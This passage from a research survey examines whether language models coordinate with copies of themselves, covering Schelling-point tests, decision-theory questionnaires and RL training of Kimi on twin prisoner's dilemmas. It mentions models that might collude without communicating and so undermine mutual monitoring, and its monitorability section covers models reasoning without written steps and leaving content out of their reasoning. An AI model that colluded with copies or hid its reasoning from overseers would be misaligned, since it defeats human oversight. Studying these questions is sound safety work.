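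One commenter objected that this was shared bias rather than real coordination, arguing that the models were repeating common patterns from their training data without thinking about each other. The reply quoted Claude's reasoning about the prompt "An island", in which it looked for a "Schelling point answer" although the instructions never used that term. The reply also suggested a baseline run of the prompts with no mention of scoring or matching.

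The experiment by Ballestero and colleagues has such a baseline, and it suggests that both sides were partly right. Pairs of models agreed 36% of the time without an incentive to match and 52% with one, so shared habits account for much of the agreement but not all of it. All five models in the forum experiment answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. A shared habit could easily explain that result, since 7 was also the most common positive number when models had no reason to match, but it could not explain the later switch from 7 to 1.

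Other studies disagree about how well models do this. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or beat people at coordinating without communication, but consistently failed when a task needed numerical common sense or a subtle sense of what stands out in a culture. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports that leading models failed to coordinate even in very simple environments, because they reasoned poorly about their partners and made little use of the meanings of words. Models' success at naming the same city may therefore depend heavily on whether a famous city is available.

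### Shared errors and internal similarity

Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence that two models are alike than agreement on a correct one, since quite different models can both be right. Ballestero and colleagues cite *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which found that models' answers are highly correlated when they are wrong. They also cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025), one of several studies showing that models often respond similarly to open-ended requests. The models in these studies had no incentive to agree, so the results bear on the 36% baseline rather than on how models respond to incentives.

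In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between models by their internal activity rather than their answers. They gave the same texts to 23 open models and scored each pair from 0 to 1, with higher scores for models that represented the texts more similarly. All 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with itself, then played a set of games. The researchers estimated how the results varied with similarity, while allowing for some models doing better with any partner.

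More similar pairs did better. Going from 0 to 1 on the similarity scale was associated with 35% more money in a public goods game and 30% more in a game where two players each demand part of a dollar and get nothing if they ask for too much. It was also associated with 88% more correct guesses in a game where one model gives a hint and the other guesses the word. The association in the two money games remained after the researchers allowed for the gap between the players' choices, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to similar models making similar choices. It was also stronger than the effect of belonging to the same model family or being the same model. Similarity in the early layers mattered most, which the researchers think suggests that a shared grasp of words and their meanings helps models cooperate.

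This is weak evidence about one-shot cooperation. The money games lasted five rounds, and after each round the players saw each other's choices and reasoning, so similar models may have understood each other's explanations more easily and adapted to them faster. The word-guessing rounds were independent, but the players still communicated through the hint. Nobody told the models how similar they were, so the results don't show that they reasoned about similarity. The measure could still be useful in a dilemma, because an experimenter could use it to give models a real similarity score that doesn't depend on their answers to a test.

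### A baseline for the prisoner's dilemma

Applying the baseline to a dilemma requires care because copies with only two options will often agree, whatever their reasons. The cooperation rate is therefore a better measure than the agreement rate.

A suitable baseline would keep the payoffs and the recipient but break the connection between the choices. For example, the prompt could say that a coin toss decides the other player's move, although that player still receives the points. A model that cooperates out of habit or concern for others should cooperate about as often in this baseline as it does with a copy. If it cooperates in 60% of baseline games and 65% of games against a copy, only the difference of 5 percentage points could be a response to the connection. Both conditions should use the same instructions about thinking. They should also use the same temperature, the setting that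 controls how random a model's answers are, because Ballestero and colleagues found that lowering it raised agreement between copies in all three of their conditions.

Kundu and colleagues came close to this by using two baselines for their similarity scores. One prompt didn't mention similarity, and the other said the score was unavailable. Gemini, Grok and Qwen already cooperated under the second prompt, so their full cooperation at a score of 100% is a large increase over the first baseline but a much smaller one over the second. An experiment therefore needs both baselines.

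A useful counterpart to the reward for differing is a game in which cooperating still takes 1 point from the player but gives the other player only half a point, so two cooperators each lose half a point. An evidential reasoner then does better by defecting, even against a perfect copy, and defecting is also better for the pair. A model that still cooperated more with a copy than with a player whose move depended on a coin toss would probably be responding to the word "copy" or misreading the payoffs.

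## Models' stated reasons and their views on decision theory

A model that cooperates more with a copy may be responding to the connection between their choices or only to the word "copy". Models usually write something before they answer, and this text is a second source of evidence. Researchers have read what models write during games and have also asked them directly about Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles.

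### Reasons given during the games

Kundu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, to check the written reasoning behind the choices in their similarity experiments for 17 predefined kinds of justification. These included maximising one's own payoff, maximising everyone's total, trusting the other player and superrationality. One piece of reasoning could contain several kinds.

Superrational arguments became steadily more common as the similarity score rose, and at their peak the judge found them in 96% of the reasoning. Every model treated its own payoff as an important consideration in every condition, but the models rarely appealed to the players' total payoff. They described the co-player as independent at low scores, as statistically correlated with them at intermediate scores, and as predictable from their own decision at high scores.

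This is evidence against altruism, and in particular against the idea that models value a co-player's points in proportion to its similarity to them, which their choices alone did not rule out. A model with that motive could have written that cooperating gives the other player 2 points. If concern for similar players had driven the cooperation, such remarks should have become more common as cooperation rose. The models' constant mention of their own payoff is weaker evidence against altruism, because the prompt told them to maximise their own points. They would probably have mentioned this goal whatever their motive, and the instruction may have discouraged them from mentioning any other.

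The 96% figure may include some arguments for defecting. The researchers defined superrationality as taking into account the symmetry between the players and the resulting likelihood that they decide alike, but a model can notice the symmetry and still defect. GPT 5.4 mini, at a score of 100%, first showed that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, then added that both players would defect because both reason the same way. A judge could easily mark this as superrational.

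### Two conclusions from the same similarity

The published examples show both kinds of argument. They use the payoffs of the standard game with 1 point added to each. At a score of 40%, Qwen 3.5 27B made the calculation that evidential decision theory (EDT) requires. It assumed that the co-player would copy its choice with 40% probability and otherwise defect, which made cooperating worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting worth 1. Qwen calculated that cooperating was better only above 50%, so it defected.

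At scores of 80% and 100%, Claude Haiku 4.5 argued that a similar player will also see that defecting dominates, so both will defect. But in another answer to the 80% prompt, it put the expected payoff at 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated.

In this answer, Claude took the score as the chance that the two choices would match, whereas Qwen took it as the chance that the co-player would copy its choice. Claude's figure of 1.4 for defecting shows this, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 only holds if the co-player does the opposite of Claude in the remaining 20% of cases. If the co-player instead defects whenever it doesn't copy Claude, defecting is worth exactly 1. Claude's choice alone could not show which reading it used, since cooperating is better under both at 80%.

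Claude's two answers also show that the reasoning in a single answer, like a single choice, is a poor guide to how a model usually responds. Gemma, too, gave both kinds of argument at a score of 60%. At 50%, where cooperating and defecting have the same expected payoff, Kimi K2.6 cooperated in one answer because the similarity made mutual cooperation attainable, and defected in another because the dominant option was safer if the score was slightly wrong. A cooperation rate between 0 and 100% may therefore come from a model that uses one argument in some answers and the other in the rest.

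### Applied and recited arguments

Models have probably been trained on texts that discuss Hofstadter's argument, so a model might produce superrational reasoning simply because such reasoning tends to follow a mention of two similar players. Qwen did more than repeat a memorised passage, since it put the prompt's own numbers into the formula, but it could have learned the formula from the same texts.

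A model can learn an argument from a text and still act on it, just as some people learn EDT from books and act on it. The argument counts as the model's reason only if it affects the choice rather than merely fitting it.

A model's written argument may influence its choice less than it appears to. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the similarity score in much the same way when it wrote no reasoning. Either the network carried out something like the calculation without writing it down, or it had learned to connect high scores with cooperation. We can't tell which from the derivations Gemini wrote at other times. Written reasoning can still affect the answer, because the model writes it first and processes it while producing the answer. But a leaning towards one option could equally have shaped the reasoning from its first sentence.

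Two experiments would help test whether a model's written reasoning explains its choice. In the first, the experimenter gives a model a partly written answer in which the expected payoffs of cooperating and defecting are swapped, and lets the model finish it. If the model still makes its usual choice, the written calculation probably didn't produce that choice. The second checks whether the reasoning accounts for a cue known to affect the choice. Gemma almost stopped cooperating when the prompt said "30% different" instead of "70% similar". If Gemma's reasoning under the new wording covers only payoffs and probabilities, and gives no reason for treating the two descriptions differently, it omits something that changed the choice.

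### Questionnaires on Newcomb-like problems

Asking a model for its views avoids some of the difficulties of a game, because the question makes clear which decision theory is at issue. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports such a test. The questions, which concern Newcomb-like problems, come from a set that Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and others published in 2024. Capability questions ask what causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) would recommend, and attitude questions ask what the model itself would do when the two theories disagree.

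In the original study of the question set, models with higher capability scores tended to side with EDT. Anthropic found the same in its recent models. Capability scores and agreement with EDT also rose when a model could do more computation before answering. Anthropic wants to know how future models might deal with copies of themselves. Models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with one another without interacting, which could make it harder to use them to monitor each other.

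"Towards EDT" may be the wrong description, however, because the attitude questions compare EDT only with CDT, and functional decision theory (FDT) agrees with EDT on most of them. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. Mythos 5 chose the answer it attributed to FDT in 100 of them. It had concluded that FDT agreed with EDT in 90 of the 102 transcripts, and with CDT against EDT in the other 12, where it chose FDT's answer 10 times. Mythos 5 had brought up FDT itself in these transcripts, so they probably overstate how often it follows the theory. Anthropic also had no expert labels for FDT's recommendations and relied on the model's own account of them.

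One of the 12 was a version of XOR Blackmail with a scandal in place of the termites, and Mythos 5 refused to pay. It gave FDT's reasons, but it also recognised the puzzle, named the Yudkowsky and Soares paper it came from, and stated the "expected answer". Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced the result. This transcript is weak evidence of a view the model would act on.

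Other models also choose FDT when the question allows that answer. The forum post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 out of 100 answers when asked which decision theory is correct.

Cooper has criticised some of the attitude questions as confounded, meaning that they measure something besides a preference between theories. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn its user when it notices that a program she has written will produce an agent that behaves more as CDT recommends than as EDT does. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 answered no in all four runs, which counts as the CDT answer. But someone could favour EDT and still think the assistant has no such duty.

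Questions like this made up 16 of the cases where Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT, so they probably make its preference look weaker than it is. They are less likely to have created the trend, because that would require more capable models to answer them differently for some unrelated reason. In 13 of the other 17 cases, FDT agreed with EDT, so most of Opus 4.7's departures from EDT were not signs of a preference for FDT, unlike those in the Mythos 5 transcripts.

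### One-boxing for one extra dollar

Changing the size of the prize in Newcomb's problem can show whether a model's answer follows from a decision theory. In early 2026, the informal questionnaire *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put the problem to seven leading models, and all of them took only the opaque box. The questionnaire then asked whether they would change their answer if the large prize were $1,001 instead of $1,000,000.

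With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking only the opaque box is now worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about $991. Taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 2,001, or about $1,010. The predictor would have to be right more than 99.95% of the time for EDT to recommend leaving the sure $1,000. FDT gives the same figures in this case because it also weighs the prize by the predictor's accuracy.

DeepSeek calculated both values and switched to taking both boxes, and Kimi switched as well. Grok calculated the same values as DeepSeek but still took only the opaque box. Claude Opus 4.5 also kept its answer, reasoning that one-boxing still yields $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is true only if the predictor is almost perfect. It also said that the size of the original prize had been part of the appeal.

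Grok's answer looks more like repeating a fixed position than applying EDT or FDT. The questionnaire collected few answers per model, some from accounts that may have stored the user's preferences, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. The method is still a good test, for the same reason that raising the benefit was in the prisoner's dilemma, because a model that merely repeats "take one box" will keep doing so when its own calculations no longer support it.

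The models' answers to the smoking lesion problem were nearly as uniform. Those that answered chose to smoke, mostly with high confidence. FDT recommends taking one box and smoking, but so does EDT with the tickle defence.

### Why more capable models reject CDT

A model's general capability helped to predict whether it would side with EDT in a scenario, even after accounting for how well it understood that scenario. This result comes from comparing capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. It is evidence against the explanation that all models are equally biased towards EDT and the more capable ones are just better at working out what it recommends.

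That leaves at least four explanations. The first is that better reasoning leads to EDT or FDT. Anthropic's finding about extra computation seems to support this, because the model's answers change while its weights stay the same. But extra computation also gives a model more time to recall what it has read and to guess which answer the questioner expects, as Mythos 5 did. A defender of CDT would also dispute that these answers are better. If reasoning is the cause, the trend should be just as strong on new problems unlike any in the training text.

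Models may also favour one-boxing and FDT because of the forum text they were trained on. People who write about decision theory online, especially on LessWrong, tend to favour one-boxing, and much of the writing in favour of FDT comes from that community. Academic philosophers lean towards two-boxing. In a 2020 survey, about 39% of them chose both boxes, more than chose any other answer. Larger surveys of the general public find an almost even split. Seven models that all take one box resemble neither group, and their preference for FDT by name is hard to explain without the forum text. But models were also trained on philosophers' writing, and the prompt can affect which view they adopt. In one forum commenter's test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes under the default wording and one box when told to ignore what philosophers think.

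The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the forum text and compare the two versions' attitudes. If forum text is the cause, the version trained without it should favor EDT and FDT much less, even if it does just as well on the capability questions.

A third explanation is imitation. Developers sometimes train their models on the output of other companies' models, so a leaning in Claude could spread to other companies' models. On a forum, the creators of the question set reported a correlation of 0.97 between capability and rejecting CDT's answers among Anthropic's models, and 0.55 among OpenAI's. But among Anthropic's flagship models, rejecting CDT correlates just as strongly with release date, so anything Anthropic changed steadily over time could explain the 0.97 as well as capability does.

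The correlation was 0.8 across all developers and 0.78 without Anthropic's models, so the trend is not confined to Claude. Other developers' models could still be copying Claude. If they are, they should shift only after the release of the Claude model they learned from. They should also reproduce its oddities, such as its answers to the confounded questions, which a model that reached EDT by its own reasoning would have no particular reason to share.

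Finally, developers may train models in settings where several agents work together, which could reward treating a copy's choice as tied to one's own. Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT correct after one course of training on games, so such training can change a model's stated views. Training could also push the other way, and Anthropic mentions an argument that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever actions bring about high reward, favours CDT. A developer could look for the effect of multi-agent training by giving the questionnaire to versions of a model saved before and after it. If multi-agent training is responsible for a shift, the shift should also be larger on questions about copies than on those about predictors and boxes.

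More than one of these explanations can be true. Forum text may supply the arguments and vocabulary, while capability determines how well a model applies them. The evidence so far supports a contribution from forum text more clearly than it supports any of the other three explanations, mainly because some models so consistently choose FDT by name.

### How well written reasoning reflects the cause of an answer

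Developers read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so whether a model's words explain its choices also matters in practice. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring a promising but fragile opportunity. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that it works better than watching actions alone, and that the leading models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way. Longer reasoning was usually more revealing. Kundu and colleagues set most of their models to low reasoning effort, so their examples are not the most informative kind.

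A model's written reasoning can mislead if the model can work out the answer without writing it down, or if it can control what it writes. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning. Later that year, Wang, Low and colleagues reported less reassuring results from a study of both abilities at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They found that better initial training on text improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. They call the two abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models improve.

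The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from tests of unreleased models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

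The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the institute's figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

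Deciding whether to cooperate at a given similarity score takes one multiplication and one comparison, far less work than a 6-minute mathematics problem. A recent model can therefore do it without writing anything, so if its written reasoning contains no superrational argument, that is poor evidence that correlation played no part. Models' ability to leave things out of their reasoning deliberately is less of a worry here, because AISI tested it only under explicit instructions and a model has no obvious motive to hide its reasons in a game about points. A more ordinary risk is that the model writes whatever explanation usually goes with such an answer.

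Written reasoning is still useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes that model's reasoning as a good reflection of what it goes on to do. Developers may also be able to strengthen this link. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their own output, and the reasoning became more consistent with the final answers. But consistency isn't enough to show acausal coordination. "We are similar, so I will cooperate" would predict cooperation even if a habit produced both the sentence and the choice.

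### What a look inside the model could add

Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity. Anthropic trains probes, which are simple detectors for signs of a particular concept in that activity, and uses another tool to translate the activity into short descriptions in ordinary language. It warns that these descriptions are not reliable readings of the model's thoughts. In tests of Mythos 5, an automated investigator used such tools to look for places where the model's internal activity did not fit its stated reasoning. Anthropic applied these methods to concerns such as dishonesty and awareness of being tested, but its findings on decision theory rest on the model's answers and transcripts. Potter and colleagues' measure of internal similarity shows how alike two models are, but not why either of them cooperates.

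A direct test for one-shot games would start with a probe for the model's estimate of how closely its choice and the co-player's are connected. The experimenter could train the probe on prompts that describe the connection in many ways, including "30% different" as well as "70% similar", so that it doesn't just detect the word "similar". She would then strengthen or weaken the model's internal activity that represents this estimate, while leaving the prompt unchanged. If the model cooperates because of the correlation, weakening the activity should make it defect, and more weakening should be needed when the benefit of cooperation is larger. If the model cooperates out of habit or concern for the other player, the change should have little effect. She could also run this test on a model that writes no reasoning and so gives no stated reasons to examine.

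Researchers could use a similar method to check models' answers to the questionnaires. Anthropic has experimented with suppressing the internal signs that a model believes it is being tested. If Mythos 5 still refused to pay in XOR Blackmail with those signs suppressed, its answer would be harder to dismiss as a guess at what the examiner wanted.

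## Experiments that train models on games against copies

Experimenters can study where a model's readiness to cooperate came from by changing its training and observing what else changes. This is more direct than relying on stated reasons and questionnaires, which don't show where that readiness came from. In the most relevant experiment so far, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026), researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on one-shot games against its own copies.

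### Thirty-two games against a copy

The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each a prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. Some told a story, such as two market stallholders each deciding whether to hold or slash their prices. Others asked for something apparently unrelated, such as a haiku scored on whether it mentioned a river. The prompts avoided words like "prisoner", "cooperate" and "twin", but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

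Half of the prompts used the standard game's payoffs. In the other half, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10 points instead of 2. An evidential reasoner should then cooperate only if she thinks her copy is more than about 92% likely to choose as she does, compared with 75% in the standard game. Four of these prompts also told Kimi that its choice had no direct effect on the copy's and that the copy might choose differently.

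Training took 70 steps. At each step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times, for a total of 512 runs. Each run's score was the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15 runs on the same prompt. The algorithm then made the kinds of answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

### Why the scoring favours defection

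Suppose *k* of the *n* runs in a group cooperate. In the standard game, a defector gets 2 points from each cooperator and nothing from the other defectors, for a total of 2*k*. A cooperator gets 1 point from each of the other *k* − 1 cooperators and loses 1 point against each of the *n* − *k* defectors, for a total of 2*k* − *n* − 1. The defector's total is therefore higher by *n* + 1. Each run faces *n* − 1 others, so the gap between their average scores is

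(*n* + 1) / (*n* − 1).

In a group of 16, this is 17/15, or about 1.13 points, however many runs cooperate:

| Cooperators among 16 runs | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

One point of the gap is the point a run gives up by cooperating. The rest arises because a run never plays against itself, so a cooperator faces one fewer cooperator than a defector does.

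A group in which every run cooperates earns more than one in which every run defects, but the algorithm never compares the two. In both groups, every run scores the average, so neither group changes the model. Only mixed groups change it, and in those the defectors always score above average. The prompts that paid 10 points push the model even harder towards defection. If 12 of the 16 runs cooperate, the gap in those games is about 7.5 points.

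Subtracting the group's average makes learning less noisy, but training would still push the model towards defection on average without it. Suppose the model cooperates with probability *q* in the standard game, so that its runs earn *q* points each on average. If *q* rises by one percentage point, each run loses an average of 0.01 points by cooperating slightly more often and gains 0.02 because its opponents do too, so average scores rise by 0.01. But the algorithm attributes only the loss to a run's choice, since the run would have faced the same opponents whichever action it took.

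This is another case of screening off, because all the runs in a group share one policy. The algorithm treats the opponents' choices as fixed, as causal decision theory (CDT) does.

### Changes in Kimi's answers

During training, cooperation gave way to defection and the average score fell. In the published reasoning for the market-stall prompt, Kimi began at step 1 by noticing that slashing prices was the dominant strategy and that its copy would notice this too. It then wavered, brought up Hofstadter's superrationality, and decided to hold its price because "I choose for both of us". It still held its price at step 35. At step 70, it again noted that the other vendor was an identical instance, but concluded that both would slash prices because its choice could not influence the other's. Both arguments were already present at step 1, so training seems to have changed which one Kimi followed.

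The training also changed Kimi's answers outside the games. When asked for the correct decision theory, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as before, across 1,000 answers. On 24 of 130 attitude questions from the set described earlier, it switched from the answer that only evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends to the one that only CDT recommends. It switched the other way on 2, for a net shift of about 32% of its EDT-only answers. Its answers to the capability questions hardly got worse, so the training did not simply make it worse at decision theory.

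Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract. A narrow habit of defecting against copies would not explain the answers to most of the questions.

Other answers suggest that Kimi did not adopt a consistent new view. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, but after training it agreed in 18 of 20 runs. Yet when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no in all 20 runs both before and after training, even though most of the forum's users favour cooperating. Kimi's reasoning suggests that it persuaded itself to agree with those users.

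Another question mentioned a survey in which LessWrong users strongly favoured taking one box, and asked whether Kimi agreed more with EDT or CDT. Training raised CDT's share of the answers from 12% to 25%. In an earlier training run, Kimi had justified the CDT answer by dismissing the forum's users as amateurs. Such hostility seems to go with the CDT answer, and training mainly made that answer more common. The untrained model already used hostile terms in just over half of its CDT answers, compared with just over a third for the trained model.

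The researchers present these results as showing that the effect is possible. They designed the training to produce it cheaply, and they think it very unlikely that developers would train a commercial model on such direct versions of the twin game. In more ordinary tasks involving several agents, the pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and noisier, although there could be far more such training. Developers might also easily override this pressure by training for the attitudes they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in commercial models.

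### Whether defecting here means following CDT

One commenter, who generally prefers functional decision theory (FDT), thought that FDT probably recommends defecting in this set-up too. One argument for this is that the algorithm rewards a run for doing better than its group, and no run does better when all 16 make the same choice. If the model cares about this relative score, it gains nothing when every run cooperates, but it gains by defecting whenever another run cooperates.

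The argument depends on what the model is trying to maximise. The prompts offered ordinary points and did not mention a group average, so a model that believed them would still gain from mutual cooperation in the standard game. Another commenter suggested explaining the scoring in the prompt, which would show whether knowing it affects the model's choices or its views on CDT.

FDT's recommendation is also less clear in the prompts that offered 10 points. If both copies cooperate with probability *q*, each earns 9*q* − 8*q*² points on average. This is highest when *q* is 9/16, so a player following the best shared policy would defect about 44% of the time. Some defection in these games is therefore not a sign of CDT, though always defecting earns zero points and is hard to justify under FDT.

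The same commenter still found Kimi's shift unsurprising, because CDT gives the simplest argument for defecting and texts often associate the two. The study lacks an important control for this explanation, a second copy of Kimi trained to defect against unrelated players, where EDT, FDT and CDT all recommend defecting. If this copy also became more favourable to CDT, the shift would come from learning to defect, or to look for dominant options, rather than from rejecting the evidential argument.

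### Reinforcement learning in Newcomb-like problems

Theory had predicted the change in behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied problems in which the reward depends on the agent's policy as well as the action it takes. The agents they studied estimate the reward from each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

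In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not the random draw that determines its choice. The opaque box holds either 10 or nothing, and the transparent box always holds 5. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, and an agent that always takes both gets 5. But under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one, because the predictor has already responded to the policy. A learner that keeps trying both actions will therefore move towards two-boxing, and its rewards will fall as it does so.

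Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both players using it is a Nash equilibrium. In the standard game, only defection meets this condition. The theorem doesn't directly cover Kimi's training, because Kimi's algorithm adjusts the policy without estimating a value for each action. Bell and colleagues leave such methods to future work, but the calculation for groups of runs shows the same result for Kimi's algorithm.

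An important exception to the theorem is a learner that stops trying two-boxing. It can keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn more. Similarly, if Kimi had cooperated in every run, the algorithm would have had no defecting runs to reinforce. The Kimi researchers suggest exploiting this by instructing a model to follow whatever policy it would selfishly want all its instances to follow. But they note that if defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points, the best shared policy cooperates only 75% of the time. Groups would then contain both cooperating and defecting runs again, and training can push the model towards always defecting.

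Language models also learn to defect in repeated games, where a selfish player can have a reason to cooperate because its choices can influence the other player in later rounds. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, rewarding each agent for its own points. Average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games, even though the models tended to cooperate before this training.

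Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got the opposite result by varying the opponents. They trained small networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Agents that played only against another learning agent ended up defecting, but agents learned to cooperate when they spent half their games against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without being told whom they faced. These agents had to work out their opponent's strategy from its moves and adapt to it. Because they adapted, other learners could push them towards cooperation, and two such agents did this to each other.

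This cooperation depends on the opponent's ability to respond, so it isn't acausal coordination. It does show that agents rewarded only for their own points can learn to cooperate. A language model trained this way might keep cooperating out of habit in a one-shot game, where the opponent can't respond to its move.

### Rewards that would teach cooperation

The simplest way to train copies to cooperate is to reward each copy with the total points they all earn. In the standard game, each act of cooperation adds 1 point to that total, so cooperators then score higher than defectors and the same algorithm favours cooperation. Piche and colleagues define a variant of their training with summed rewards, which encourages agents to maximise overall welfare. Developers who train several copies to work together on a task may well reward them this way.

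But a model trained on shared rewards can learn to cooperate without reasoning about correlation. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who is paid the combined total will also cooperate, because her own act raises it. The trained model may have learned to value the total. If so, it should also cooperate with a player who chooses by coin toss.

Other training methods would reward cooperation because the copies choose alike:

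- **Shared random draws.** If the software used the same random numbers for both copies, identical prompts would always produce identical answers. Cooperating would then earn 1 point and defecting 0, and an ordinary learner would find this out.
- **Selection of whole policies.** A developer could make many slightly different versions of a model, let each play against itself, and keep those with the highest scores. A version that cooperates with probability *q* earns *q* points in the standard game, so this favours cooperators. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies come to choose the one with the highest evidential expected utility.
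- **An evidential overseer.** Oesterheld (2019) studies agents that maximise a score from an overseer, who bases it on the expected value of what the agent does. He shows that in some situations the overseer's decision theory describes the agent's behaviour. For example, an overseer who sees only one copy's choice and expects the other to match it would give cooperating a score of 1 and defecting a score of 0.

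If the overseer knew the policy too well, she would learn nothing about the copy from the choice she sees, just as a model that knows its own cooperation rate learns nothing about the copy from its own choice. Her scores would then train the model to defect.

Researchers have not yet compared these methods on a language model in the twin game. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements a learner that does this for simple Newcomb-like problems. This learner has no prior knowledge of decision theory, while Kimi already knew the arguments for both choices.

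### Transfer as a test of reasoning

Training removed Kimi's cooperation with copies, and other rewards could probably produce it, so this behaviour depends on training. It could still result from reasoning, just as a child who learned long division at school still works out each answer. Training could give a model a habit of cooperating, a concern for its copies, or a way of reasoning about them.

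These possibilities differ in what should happen in games the model wasn't trained on. The table gives the predictions for a model that has learned to defect against its copies:

| New test | It now reasons causally | It has a habit of defecting | It cares less about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor | Takes both boxes more often | No change | No change |
| A one-sided gift to a recipient with no choice | No change | May give less | Gives less |
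| The standard game, but the software repeats the model's own choice for the co-player | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

The last test is especially useful because it keeps the payoffs the same and changes only how the choices are connected. The model's choice now causes the co-player's choice, so CDT recommends cooperating. A model that still defected would have learned to pick the option that looks dominant in the payoff table instead of reasoning about causes.

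Kimi's answers about predictors fit the first column, but they come from a questionnaire. Choices in games would be stronger evidence, particularly in games with unfamiliar payoffs and stories. Kimi also answered differently about the twin game depending on whether LessWrong was mentioned, which shows that wording can undo the change.

The reverse experiment would bear more directly on acausal coordination. An experimenter could train a model to cooperate with copies in the standard game alone, then test it while varying the benefit, the stated correlation and the identity of the co-player. If the model had learned to reason evidentially, it should cooperate with a correlated stranger and defect against a copy whose move is decided by a coin toss. It should also accept a weaker correlation when the benefit is larger. The experimenter should run the same tests before training, because some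 models already switch between cooperating and defecting at about the right scores, and only a change from those earlier results could be credited to the training.
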